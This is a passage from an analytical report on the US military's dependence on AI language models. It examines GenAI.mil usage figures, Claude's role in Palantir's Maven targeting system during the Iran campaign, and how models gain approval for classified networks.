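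Michael spoke three weeks after that report, so use may have grown by then. AFCEA's *GenAI.mil*, an article that Google sponsored, cites June remarks by Hegseth that put the total at more than 77 million prompts. That averages 380,000 to 440,000 a day since launch, depending on the day in June, which hardly changes the ceiling. The recent pace looks much faster, though. If the total rose from 57 million on May 22 to 77 million by June 12, staff were sending about 1.4 million prompts each working day. Even then, 1.5 million daily users would have averaged slightly less than one prompt each. Hegseth also put the number of unique users at 1.3 million, which is fewer than Michael said used AI every day.

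Michael said "using AI," not "using GenAI.mil," so he could have been including other tools. But he was describing the results of putting Gemini on the unclassified network, and it would be quite a coincidence if the number of daily users across all tools matched the platform's cumulative total.

The number of documents loaded into the platform can show whether use was growing along with the user count. Users had loaded more than 4 million by March 10 (Engadget), 6.9 million by May 22 (CDO Magazine) and 11 million by August 13 (CNAS).

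| Period | Prompts a day | Documents a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 9 to March 10 | 440,000 | 44,000 |
| March 10 to May 22 | 230,000 | 40,000 |
| May 22 to August 13 | No figure for the full period | 49,000 |

Documents per day rose by only about 10% between the first period and the last, while the number of users rose from 1.2 million to 1.7 million. Prompts per day fell by almost half in the spring. Some of this may come from rounding, stale figures or a change in what counts as a prompt (Engadget's 40 million were "unique" prompts). But the pattern is what one would expect if many people tried the platform in its first weeks and then used it little. By late May the average user had sent about 44 prompts, or two a week since launch.

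### What drives the count besides need

The Pentagon introduced GenAI.mil to all its staff at once. At the launch, Michael promised AI on the desktops of 3 million people, "every single one" (DefenseScoop, 2025). Staff learned of the tool from an unexpected pop-up that some took for a cybersecurity test (Lopez, 2025, *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool*). Posters followed, as did an email in which Hegseth wrote, "I expect every member of the department to log in," and told staff to make the tool part of their daily work immediately.

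Officials have since disagreed about how much pressure there was. Kliger told Nextgov that the growth had been "organic" and that the department doesn't prescribe how staff use the tools. Glassman told DefenseScoop on the same day that leaders were "cattle-driving" everything into GenAI.mil and that staff were "pressurized to use it." The Navy calls GenAI.mil the "mandated platform." In DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here*, a senior Army official said that earlier AI tools had felt more optional. But an Air Force enlisted leader in the same article said he didn't feel forced, and had decided to ignore the platform until somebody gave him specific guidance. If staff were ordered to log in but nobody made them use the platform for particular tasks, there would be many users and not much use per person, which roughly matches the prompt figures.

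The Pentagon also closed some of the alternatives. NIPRGPT's 700,000 past users lost access to it on December 31, at about the same time that GenAI.mil passed a million users. On June 26, CDAO moved GAMECHANGER, a search tool for more than 50,000 defense policy documents, onto GenAI.mil and stopped supporting the old version. Anyone who still needed the tool to search policies then became a GenAI.mil user, even if they didn't want a chatbot.

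Closures like these make the user count a worse measure of need, but they are also a sign of growing dependence, because each one removes a substitute. One defense official told DefenseScoop that people were "furious" about losing NIPRGPT for a platform that could do less. The Army kept its older models running, and the Coast Guard, which belongs to the Department of Homeland Security, is developing its own chatbot. Both would have a fallback if GenAI.mil went away, at least for simple work. A list of the tools an agency has shut down may therefore be a better indicator of dependence than the user count of the remaining platform.

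Staff cuts could matter even more. Glassman said that the government's resignation program had cost the department "some really, really good people" and that GenAI.mil arrived as the losses were being felt. He described a team that used the platform to write a report for Congress with fewer people than before and considered the result its best in five years. Michael cited a congressional report that used to take 200 hours of staff time and now takes five. If the office has since let those people go, losing the model would leave 195 hours of work with nobody to do it. Neither official said how many jobs the department had cut, or declined to refill, because of AI, which would be far more useful to know than another user count.

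### Agents

Officials also cite the number of agents that staff have built. An agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a multi-step task without a person directing each step. In April Glassman said that staff had built 100,000 in the two weeks since the tools for building them came into use, though The Next Web reported the period as just under five weeks. Three weeks later Stanley told Congress that the platform had deployed "over 60,000." CDAO cited "hundreds of thousands" in a June notice, and Marcuse again gave the figure as 100,000 in August. Staff may have built many agents that they never used, which would explain why Stanley's number was lower than Glassman's, but nobody has published a definition for these counts.

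CDO Magazine reported more than 870,000 agent sessions by late May, which gives a rough idea of how much the agents were used. That is between 9 and 15 sessions per agent, depending on whether one uses Glassman's count of agents or Stanley's. Some of those sessions must have been with Google's eight ready-made agents, which leaves fewer for the agents that staff built. A few agents may be in constant use, but the typical one looks like an experiment.

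In September one official told Vincent, "I can't build agents." The official also could not connect other software to GenAI.mil or use it inside an email inbox, and claimed to get as much done in 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription as in four hours on government systems. This does not necessarily contradict the 100,000 figure. GenAI.mil's Agent Designer lets people describe an assistant in ordinary language and use it within the platform, while the official probably meant agents that work across other systems.

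An assistant that drafts after-action reports from uploaded files is little more than a saved set of instructions, and its owner could probably rebuild it on another model in an afternoon. An agent that reads incoming mail, updates a database and passes work to other agents takes much longer to replace, so it is a stronger sign of dependence. In the AFCEA article, a Google manager who is also an Air Force reservist said that the agents he sees are mostly low-risk and administrative, with people checking the output. The article also describes a next stage in which agents are tied to standard military roles, so that they stay in place when people change jobs every two or three years. If that happens, whole offices would come to rely on agents that no one there had built, and it would be worth tracking the number of such agents.

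### Audits and better measures

Neither the Government Accountability Office nor the Pentagon's inspector general appears to have published an audit of GenAI.mil's usage figures, and no representative survey of staff appears to be public. DefenseScoop's interviews are useful for understanding early reactions, but they cover only a few people, most of them anonymous, in the first ten days after launch. The Next Web noted in June that the Pentagon had released no error rates or quality assessments. Comparable running counts from intelligence agencies and allied militaries are hard to find, so it is difficult to tell whether the American numbers are unusual.

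The most useful statistics would be how many people bring the same task to the model every week and how much of their office's output of that kind passes through it. The Pentagon could compile at least the first from its own logs. Officials have instead shared case studies, such as a logistics lab whose director cut the drafting of work statements "from weeks to hours." Glassman doubted that there would be "cold, hard metrics" for the gains and compared measuring them to measuring what offices gained from replacing typewriters with Microsoft Word. The comparison is fair and slightly worrying, since offices came to depend on word processors without anyone recording when they could no longer go back to typewriters.

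An outage would be the most direct test of dependence. If GenAI.mil failed for two days, an observer could look for missed deadlines, requests for extensions and the work that managers chose to do by hand. There has been little to observe so far. In a February release, the War Department claimed 100% uptime since launch, and Google said in April that the first month had passed with "zero downtime." Reliable service also gives staff less reason to practice their old methods.

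A shortage of computing power may partly substitute for that test. Harper reported that Stanley said in September that the department lacks the capacity for all the AI people want to add and needs to match the size of each model to the job. If the Pentagon has to ration access, it will first protect the offices whose work it thinks cannot wait, and these may well not be the ones with the most users. Stanley testified in May that GenAI.mil had over 1.2 million users and Maven had over 50,000. The military had come to rely on Claude in Maven.

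## Use in targeting and intelligence analysis

Commanders use Maven to choose and order strikes, so losing it in a war would do serious harm. Claude was only one part of Maven, though, so evidence that commanders rely on Maven does not show that they rely on a language model. Many public claims about AI in the Iran war do not distinguish between the two.

### How the language model fits into Maven

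Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, fed Maven data from 179 sources in 2024, according to CSIS, and the number has grown since. The system can take in drone video, satellite images, radar and signals intelligence. Computer-vision models, a different technology from language models, search the images and draw yellow boxes around possible targets. Analysts then confirm or reject the labels.

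The language model works mostly with text. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes Claude as quickly scanning and summarizing relevant documents for Maven. According to Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer of Maven cited by CSIS, language models can also look for patterns across thousands of computer-vision detections and help develop possible courses of action. An analyst might ask in plain English which air-defense units have moved in the past week and get a written answer, instead of reading the reports and comparing the maps.

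CSIS, drawing on unpublished company documents, also describes three Palantir tools that let users build on the model. Maven Threads answers questions about documents that a user uploads, Maven Agent Studio gives assistants access to an organization's information and tools, and Maven Logic lets people who cannot program build and release functions that call a language model.

Maven Logic probably contributes most to dependence. An intelligence section might use it to build a function that reads each night's reports, pulls out the places and units they mention, compares these with the target list and sends the differences to the morning shift. The function's author adjusts the prompt until the model's answers are in the right format, then connects them to the next step. Another model may format its answers differently, causing the next step to fail or, worse, accept a wrong entry. A section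 could probably repair a dozen such functions quickly, but a command with thousands, many written by people who have since moved to other posts, would struggle. Nobody seems to have published how many such functions Maven contains.

CSIS also raises the possibility that engineers use Claude to write Maven's own software, though neither the government nor its contractors have confirmed this. This reliance would be easier to end, because code Claude had already written would keep working without it.

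Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes the military's targeting process in six steps, following an account by Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*. The table adds what Maven's software does at each step. No official account covers every step, so the last column is an inference from the public descriptions.

| Step | What the software does | What people do | Likely effect of losing the language model |
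| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Request | Little | A commander asks for options | None |
| Target database | Computer vision marks objects; the language model summarizes reports and looks for patterns | Intelligence staff check labels, compile possible targets and keep a no-strike list | Detection continues, but reading takes much longer |
| Weapons | An algorithm ranks aircraft and other strike assets by time, distance and fuel | A specialist matches munitions to targets | Small |
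| Legal advice | Unclear | A lawyer tells the commander the consequences of each strike | Probably small |
| War plan | The language model proposes courses of action | Planners turn the database into a plan | Drafting slows |
| Orders | Maven passes on the order and shows the result | Operations staff issue orders to units | Small |

### On top of the process, or part of it

In March 2026, Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, described Claude's role as limited. She said it sat "on top" of existing software, appeared only in certain places, and worked more like a chatbot than an agent, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* It had no connection to anything that could fire a weapon. Defense One also concluded that Claude looked like an add-on. Maven's tools for combining data and assessing damage are older than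 any large language model, and Palantir's platform had offered other models before Claude reached classified networks.

Kahn has no obvious stake in how important Claude looks. Her account and Defense One's are good evidence that Maven's software could run without Claude, but weaker evidence that the staff could still do their jobs at a wartime pace. A model added to an existing process can become necessary without any change to the software, because a section loses people or a commander starts to rely on getting answers within minutes.

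A useful test of dependence is whether the next person in the process has to wait for the model's output, and whether someone could produce it another way in time. According to CSIS, Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, told an interviewer that analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analyzing it. Maven probably saves them time mostly by putting the data in one place, a benefit the military would keep if it lost the language model. It would lose any time the model saves on reading, but no published estimate separates the two savings.

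The system Kahn described was also about to change. CSIS describes examples that Palantir published in March in which AI agents take detections from drone sensors and recommend next steps. These examples show what Palantir hopes to sell, and units may not use anything like them. But Albergotti also reports that Palantir expects language models to do more of the planning, which would move them from the top of the process into the middle.

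### Claims from the Iran campaign

The most widely repeated figure is that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours. The website Vision of Humanity attributes it to Central Command, which had an incentive to present the campaign as overwhelming. The count is plausible. In *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, found that the first days of bombing hit far more sites than any recent US or Israeli campaign.

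AI's contribution to that total is much less certain. Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, say that fixed targets in Iran probably came from a list the US had compiled over decades, and that AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets.

The pace of targeting soon fell. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Project Maven, recalled about 6,000 targets after ten days in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). The White House counted more than 13,000 after 38 days, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). These figures imply about 600 a day in the first ten days and about 250 a day over the next four weeks. CSIS put the later pace higher, at 300 to 500 a day, according to Al-Monitor (2026). By July the head of Central Command had told Washington that the target list was "mostly exhausted," according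 to an Axios story cited in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Faster processing helps less when few targets are left, so losing the model would probably have done the most harm in the war's first weeks.

Some retellings gave Claude a larger role. The Jerusalem Post wrote that Claude had suggested hundreds of targets and supplied precise coordinates. The Decoder later wrote that the model had suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but it may have confused the number suggested with the number struck.

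The claim that language models let the military handle five times as many targets a day is less well supported. CSIS traces it to an unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite imagery. The official told Manson, for her book, that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. GZERO Media (2026) reports this as five times as many targets per day. No test or baseline is public. NGA ran part of Maven until March 2026, so the official was praising a program that the agency had helped build.

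The claim is hard to reconcile with the number of strikes. A tenfold gain followed by a fivefold gain is a fiftyfold gain, so if the claim applied to strikes, the 1,000 on the first day would imply an old capacity of 20 a day. CSIS calls those 1,000 a tenfold increase over the time before Maven, which implies 100 a day. The official more likely meant the number of possible targets a team can process, since the number of strikes also depends on aircraft and munitions. If the claim is right, a team that lost its language model would work at a fifth of its previous speed, which would be a serious loss in a war, but still ten times faster than before Maven.

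In October, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours with AI (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Assuming 40-hour weeks, his claim amounts to a thousandfold reduction in labor, from 4,000 hours to four.

4 hours ÷ 1,000 strikes ≈ 14 seconds per strike

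Sankar was probably describing how one person assembles a plan from targets that others have already reviewed, since nobody can check the intelligence behind a target in 14 seconds. If so, the comparison leaves out much of the work. He sells the product, and in the same interview he said that replacing Claude had no operational impact. By then the Pentagon was using models from xAI, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, so his figure is not evidence that it depended on any one of them. But if commands cut their planning staff to match that figure, they would depend on language models in general.

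Sankar made a more modest claim in March, when he said that US forces had carried out more than twice as many strikes a day as in earlier conflicts of this scale, according to Fox News' *Palantir executive says AI enabling rapid battlefield planning*. Stanley also gave differing figures in his May testimony to Congress, where he argued for more investment in AI. He credited the Pentagon's data systems with cutting targeting timelines from days to seconds, and a page later with cutting the time needed to synchronize targeting from weeks to hours. These figures could all be true of different tasks, but an outsider would need to know which task each one describes to estimate the effect of losing the model.

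### "Independent of AI"

Emil Michael said in June that a specialist group draws up target lists "independent of AI," according to DefenseScoop. He said AI then helps decide when to strike by accounting for the weather and the positions of US and allied forces. As the Pentagon's negotiator with Anthropic, Michael had reasons to play down AI's role, and a strike on a school had raised doubts about targets chosen by machines.

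Other officials described a larger role for AI. A Central Command spokesperson told Manson that AI tools help generate "points of interest," which sounds like the first stage of a target list. In March, Stanley told a Palantir conference that users could go from identifying a target to striking it "all from one system," according to Klare.

The officials may have meant different lists, which would explain much of this disagreement. People compile the long-standing lists of fixed sites, and software helps find moving targets. The word "generate" adds to the confusion. Klare writes that Maven with Claude can generate target lists by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by importance. A model could do that even if people had chosen every target on the list. Manson similarly says that language models do not find the targets but speed up the steps toward a decision.

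Even if Michael was right, the military could still depend on AI, however it chooses its targets. It would if AI worked out the timing that keeps aircraft from endangering friendly forces and people could no longer do that by hand quickly enough.

### Reliance among staff

On the first day of the war, a US missile strike hit a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 150 people. Stan notes that a Bloomberg investigation published in September dealt partly with reliance on AI among some Central Command staff. O'Connor writes that several media reports attributed the strike to over-reliance on AI, outdated intelligence and ignored warnings. But Klare cites officials who told *The New York Times* in March that new technology was unlikely to be responsible, and Albergotti's sources blamed human analysts. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

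How staff worked matters more here than whether AI caused the strike. If some of them accepted system output they would once have checked, part of the manual process had already lapsed. The evidence covers only some staff in one command and does not distinguish reliance on the language model from reliance on Maven as a whole.

Automation bias is people's tendency to trust a machine's output more than they should. Kahn, who studies automation bias, expected that replacing Claude would make it slightly worse for a while, because staff would keep watching for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. She thought the switch would be hardest on the power users who had built the most customized workflows.

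### Maven's spread, and other agencies

In September Stanley said that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems and was being extended beyond targeting to logistics, readiness and budgeting (Defense One, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, 2026). It had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 in September (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). CSIS gives a figure of more than 20,000 for May 2025, so the number has doubled about every seven months, close to the six months Palantir claims. Stanley's May testimony fits less well, because it describes a fourfold increase in users but a total of just over 50,000. The fourfold increase may refer to Central Command alone.

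Rules about how staff must work are better indicators of dependence than these counts. DefenseScoop reports that the Marine Corps has ordered the use of a new app inside Maven for situation reports. Stanley told Congress that European Command has built a command system on Maven to replace its older shared map of the battlefield. A unit that reports through Maven and has retired its old map cannot easily work for a day without Maven. Much of this makes the military depend on Palantir, though. It adds to dependence on language models only where the new apps use one, and public descriptions rarely specify which apps do.

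NGA has said more than most agencies about its use of AI. In 2025 its then director, Vice Admiral Whitworth, said that Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, "choosing and dismissing targets on the battlefield," according to Airwars. The agency used AI so routinely that it created a standard label for intelligence products made with it. Whitworth also said that by June 2026 Maven would begin sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence that "no human hands" had touched, Tom's Hardware reports. If NGA carried out that plan, it would be a clear sign of dependence on automation, because analysts would no longer practice writing those products. But the plan does not show that NGA needs a language model, because a fixed template filled in by computer vision might be enough.

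NATO allies also use Maven, according to CSIS. Stanley's testimony describes a shared digital environment that the United States, NATO and the European Union use to coordinate aid and training for Ukraine. Neither account identifies the language model, if any, that allied versions contain. An ally that adopts an American system may have to change models because of a dispute between the US government and a vendor.

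Much less is public about the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications. CSIS says that parts of the intelligence community use Maven but does not name either agency. Both handle huge amounts of text, and language models should help most with that kind of work, so the agencies could be deeply dependent on AI vendors with little public evidence of it.

### Inventories, leaks and boasts

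Most US agencies have to publish a list of how they use AI. Executive Order 13960 introduced these inventories in 2020, and Congress wrote the requirement into law two years later. Guidance issued by the White House budget office in April 2025 exempts the Defense Department and the intelligence community. The Department of Homeland Security does publish an inventory, so outsiders can learn more from these lists about AI in immigration enforcement than about AI in targeting. A Pentagon inventory would help, but probably only to a limited extent, because entries usually give a system's purpose and whether it is in operation, and would not show how many people could still do the work without it.

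The military's own records may also have gaps. Airwars and *The Independent* asked about a US strike in Iraq in February 2024 that killed a 20-year-old student. A Central Command official had said at the time that AI helped identify targets for the operation, which hit more than 85 targets. A spokesperson first said there was no indication that AI was used in the targeting, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes the official had described. If commands do not record where they use AI, even a well-meant inventory would miss much of it. NGA's labels suggest that such records are feasible.

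Leaks about military use of AI can come quickly, but confirmation may take longer. Startmag's *The Pentagon drops Anthropic and puts Palantir in difficulty* reports that in early March Reuters could not confirm that US forces had used Palantir's software in the strikes on Iran. Within days Stanley was promoting Maven at Palantir's conference. Evidence about older operations has taken far longer to emerge. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes how Maven's computer vision picked out a vehicle during the 2019 raid on the leader of Islamic State, a role that became public only years later. The chance to set terms could pass well before such evidence appears.

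Officials and vendors also choose what to disclose. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war, according to Al-Monitor, yet both have quoted impressive figures at conferences. Palantir executives say that the military cannot do without Maven but can easily change the model inside it, and the company benefits if both claims are true. The Marine Corps order about situation reports is better evidence than these conference speeches.

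### Signs of deep integration

The clearest sign of dependence would be a targeting staff that had shrunk because software did its work. The Army exercises with a 20-person targeting cell suggest this is possible, but they do not show that any jobs were cut. Comparing the number of analysts and planners each command was authorized to employ before and after it adopted Maven would provide much better evidence.

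Staffing matters for target review as well as planning. Hegseth halved the staff of the Pentagon's main testing office and closed its center for protecting civilians, according to a Brennan Center report cited by Tom's Hardware. An official told NPR (2026) that Central Command had only one person left working on reducing civilian casualties. These cuts may have had nothing to do with AI, but they leave fewer people to check targets by hand.

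Lost manual skill is harder to see, because nobody announces it. Military staff change jobs so often that five years after a targeting cell adopts a system, few of its members will have worked there without it. Claude reached classified networks only in late 2024, so many of the people using it in 2026 must have remembered working without a language model, while fewer would have remembered working without Maven. This suggests that the military could still have managed without language models in 2026, though more slowly, and that doing so will become harder each year.

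An outsider could check whether training courses still teach the manual method and whether units still practice with the system switched off. An exercise that timed the same team with Maven, with Maven but no language model, and with neither would come close to measuring the monthly loss directly. No results from such an exercise appear to be public. Commanders have good reason to run these exercises anyway, because an enemy may attack the networks and data centers the system needs. Stanley told Congress that Iran had struck commercial data centers in the Gulf in the first days of the war.

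Work rates that no human team could match are another sign. At Whitworth's 1,000 decisions an hour, each member of a 20-person team would have 72 seconds per decision, far too little to gather the data by hand. But a high rate does not prove dependence, because the military could accept a slower one and strike fewer targets. The military becomes committed to the rate once its other plans assume it. In September, according to Harper, Stanley questioned whether the Pentagon's supply chains could sustain a campaign like the one that hit 13,000 targets in 38 days, and said his office was preparing for fights of 90, 120 and 180 days. If the military orders munitions and schedules aircraft for that pace, it would have to rewrite its war plans as well as its software to return to slower targeting.

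## Approval to run on classified networks

Staff on a classified network cannot sign up for unapproved commercial products, so a command that loses its language model can switch only to another model approved for that network. If officials have approved just one model, no competitor can replace it quickly. The number of approved substitutes is therefore a promising indicator of dependence, although outsiders have trouble counting them.

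### The approval path

A model runs inside a cloud service, and often inside an integrator's platform too, so several layers need permission.

| Stage | What it covers | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FedRAMP | Unclassified cloud services for any federal agency | An agency that wants the service, relying on an outside assessor's tests |
| Provisional authorization at an Impact Level | Cloud services that hold Pentagon data, up to secret | The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) |
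| Intelligence Community Directive 503 | Intelligence systems, including top-secret clouds | Officials in the intelligence agencies |
| Authorization to operate | One organization's own system | An official of the organization that will use it |

Under FedRAMP, once one civilian agency accepts the results of a cloud service's assessment, others can reuse them instead of inspecting the service themselves. Phillips (2024), a Microsoft executive, describes extensive documentation, testing and auditing by independent assessors. A joint board also used to grant some approvals, and AWS reports that its approval from that board is now a "FedRAMP Certification."

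The Pentagon adds requirements that grow with the sensitivity of the data. Under DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025), Impact Level 2 is for public and other low-risk data, Levels 4 and 5 are for sensitive unclassified data, and Level 6 is for data classified up to secret. FedRAMP approval is normally enough for Level 2. A newer version of the guide, from December 2025, keeps the same four levels, according to *DoD Cloud Computing SRG* by the vendor Knox Systems. Officials also speak of an Impact Level 7 for more highly classified systems, but the guide stops at secret, so outsiders can't look up what Level 7 requires.

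To get approval for Levels 4 to 6, a vendor needs an office in the Pentagon to sponsor its service and provide at least two people to help review it, according to DISA's *DoD Cloud Authorization Process* (2024). DISA checks that the paperwork is ready, and an outside assessor tests the service. A team from DISA and the sponsor then reviews the results while the vendor fixes the faults. DISA drafts a recommendation, a security working group comments on it, and DISA's authorizing official decides. The approval has an expiration date, and the vendor must pass regular checks to keep it.

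Level 6 also requires cleared staff and facilities, infrastructure separate from the vendor's other clouds, and an existing contract with a federal department or agency. A rival therefore needs a government customer before it can qualify, and an agency that is happy with its current model has little reason to sponsor a second. If few models are approved, the reason may be a lack of sponsors more than a lack of capable vendors.

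DISA's approval means only that a service is secure enough to host the data. The organization that wants to use it must still accept the risk to its own system by granting an authorization to operate. That authorization usually applies only within the organization, though DISA can approve some services for the whole Pentagon. Both decisions are about security, so a model can pass them and still be bad at reading intelligence reports.

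Intelligence agencies approve products under their own directive. Microsoft (2025) announced in January that 26 more products in its top-secret cloud were authorized under that directive, including Azure OpenAI Service, which provides OpenAI's models. The service needed a separate decision from DISA to handle the military's secret data.

DISA's briefing gives no typical duration for the process, but it warns that inexperienced reviewers from the sponsor will prolong it. DISA approved Azure OpenAI for Levels 4 and 5 in September 2024 and for Level 6 about five months later, in early February 2025 (Phillips, 2025, *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels*). That interval is probably a poor guide for a newcomer, because Microsoft already had a secret cloud and may have prepared both applications at once. Kahn, the former Pentagon official, told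 Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office on classified networks "takes months and months and months."

### How an approved host speeds things up

A cloud that already holds secret data has the guarded buildings, cleared staff and monitored connections that a model needs. Under DISA's rules, a service built on an approved cloud inherits that cloud's compliance. The service still needs its own approval, but reviewers can concentrate on what is new.

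Claude became available on classified networks in November 2024 through a Palantir environment that, according to Anthropic and Palantir, already had Level 6 accreditation. The companies cited accreditations for Palantir and AWS, but none for Claude itself. Reviewers may have treated the model as a new part of an approved platform, in which case "Claude's approval" partly means the approval of its host.

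An observer should track hosts as well as models, because a host that can carry several vendors' models shortens the route to approval for all of them. Microsoft's classified clouds also include a tool for running open-source models, according to Phillips, so by spring 2025 agencies could, at least in principle, run a model there that no vendor could withdraw.

Models hosted on the same cloud share its weaknesses. If the cloud loses its approval, the services built on it may lose theirs, although DISA calls revocation an extreme measure. Having three models on one cloud therefore protects an agency against losing one of the models, but not against losing the cloud. DISA also requires six months' notice before a cloud provider changes owners, partly to give users time to leave, but removing Claude took longer than six months.

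### Whether Claude was the only approved model

In early 2026, Axios described Claude as "the only model available in the military's classified systems" in *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). Tiron (2026) wrote in *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* that until recently no other AI system could operate in the Pentagon's classified cloud. Scientific American made a narrower claim, that Claude was the only large language model "publicly known" to be operating there.

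Microsoft's announcements contradict the stronger versions of this claim. OpenAI's models were authorized in Microsoft's top-secret cloud by January 2025 and at Level 6 a few weeks later. Washington Technology's *Microsoft’s Azure OpenAI authorized for all defense operations* (2025) publicly reported the Level 6 approval that April. Phillips named Palantir as an early adopter of the service in both classified clouds. So Palantir, which ran Claude inside Maven, already had access to another frontier vendor's models on classified systems about a year before the dispute.

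Some of the confusion arises because approvals apply to a particular service, not to a company. Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* reported that ChatGPT, unlike Claude, had no clearance for top-secret use. That can be consistent with Microsoft's account, because ChatGPT is OpenAI's own product, while Azure OpenAI is Microsoft's. The difference can also matter a great deal for terms of use. Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models Despite Ban* cites a Wired report that the Pentagon tried OpenAI's models through Microsoft in 2023, when OpenAI's policies still prohibited military use. Microsoft said its own terms applied to the service.

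It is unclear why the Pentagon was still, in Michael's words, "solely reliant on one model." The approved OpenAI models may have been older or weaker, or nobody may have built and tested Maven's workflows on them. The second explanation fits his complaint that adding models to protected systems takes a lot of work. In either case, someone counting approvals in January 2026 would have found at least two frontier vendors on secret networks and underestimated the Pentagon's dependence on one of them. Approving a substitute removes one obstacle to switching, though probably not the largest in this case.

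### The agreements of 2026

The Pentagon then quickly signed up other companies. xAI reached a deal for classified systems in February, according to an Axios story cited by Senator Warren (2026) in a letter to Hegseth. OpenAI followed within days, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026). News of a Google agreement emerged at the end of April, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work*.

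On May 1 the Department of War announced a larger group of companies in its release *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. The release now lists SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The companies "will provide resources to deploy their capabilities" at Impact Levels 6 and 7. The department gave no date for any approval or launch.

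Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) went further than the release, describing the companies' AI as "now approved" for both levels. But it also quotes a Pentagon spokesperson saying that some companies were still finalizing contract details. It reports that Oracle joined only hours after the first announcement, which suggests that the list reflected the progress of negotiations rather than the completion of eight security reviews.

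Also, not all eight companies are substitutes for Claude, because only OpenAI, Google and SpaceX were established sellers of their own frontier models. The Pentagon called all eight "frontier" AI companies, but Michael told CNBC that the group included infrastructure companies such as Microsoft and AWS, which mainly host models in this setting. Oracle's role is probably similar. Reflection had not publicly released a model by July, according to Warren's letter, and Nvidia is mainly a chip company, though it also makes open models.

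| Date | Model or companies | What the public evidence supports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2024 | Claude, through Palantir and AWS | Availability on an approved host |
| January 2025 | OpenAI's models, through Microsoft | Authorization in a top-secret cloud |
| February 2025 | OpenAI's models, through Microsoft | Authorization at Level 6 |
| February 2026 | xAI and OpenAI, separately | Agreements for classified systems |
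| May 2026 | Eight companies | Agreements for Levels 6 and 7 |
| September 2026 | ChatGPT and Grok in Maven | Use, according to Michael |

The last row is the best evidence that the Pentagon had working substitutes. According to Vincent, Michael told reporters that Maven had moved off Claude "months ago" and that its users found Grok much faster than ChatGPT or Claude. He was describing models in use, whereas the May release described only plans. Warren had asked in July what tests the Pentagon runs to compare companies' models on a particular task. The results would show whether the new models can do Claude's old work, but none appear to be public.

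### The 203 days it took to add ChatGPT

ChatGPT's arrival on GenAI.mil is one of the few cases in which both the announcement and launch dates are public. OpenAI announced on February 9, 2026, that it was bringing the product to the platform. The Department of War launched it 203 days later, on August 31, with accreditation at Level 5.

In mid-June, OpenAI still expected to finish in about three weeks, according to *OpenAI's ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in 'early July'* (Kelley and Konkel, 2026). It took eleven weeks, so vendors' launch dates deserve some skepticism even when the launch is close.

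A former defense official who took part in similar tests called the process "arduous" in Nextgov/FCW's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). Engineers have to find computing capacity, track users and their security conditions, and anticipate what people will ask. DISA builds the environment, while the National Security Agency looks for ways an attacker could get in or the model could get out.

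The new service took more than half a year, even though it was for an unclassified network and the Pentagon was already familiar with OpenAI's technology. DISA had approved OpenAI's models at Level 5 through Microsoft about 17 months before the February announcement, and OpenAI said the new product would run on government cloud infrastructure that was already authorized.

Grok seems to have taken even longer. According to Nextgov/FCW, the Pentagon signed an agreement to add it around the time GenAI.mil opened in December 2025, but it arrived nearly nine months later, on the same day as ChatGPT. Axios had reported in February that ChatGPT and Grok were available on unclassified systems. That may have been true of other military tools, but neither model reached GenAI.mil until about six months after the report.

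These delays far exceed the Pentagon's target. In the January strategy memo from the Department of War (2026), Hegseth ordered officials to get the latest models to users within 30 days of public release, and made this a main criterion for buying models. ChatGPT's delay of 203 days was almost seven times as long. The comparison is a little unfair, since updating a model that is already in place should be easier than installing a new product.

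The 203 days are also an uncertain guide to how long an agency would need to replace a model it had lost. They include engineering work as well as security review, and no war effort depended on getting ChatGPT approved. Officials in a hurry can shorten the process. In his memo, Hegseth created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law, and he told officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war. Faster approval reduces dependence on the current vendor, but it may also mean a less thorough check of the replacement.

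On a classified network the rules are stricter, but an approved host may save more time than the rules cost. Going by Michael's account, OpenAI's models were at work in Maven months before staff could use ChatGPT on GenAI.mil. Microsoft's existing Level 6 approval might explain this, although the Pentagon has not disclosed which route it used. (Officials' estimates of how long replacements would take to recertify belong to the story of Claude's removal.)

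### Which approvals the public can check

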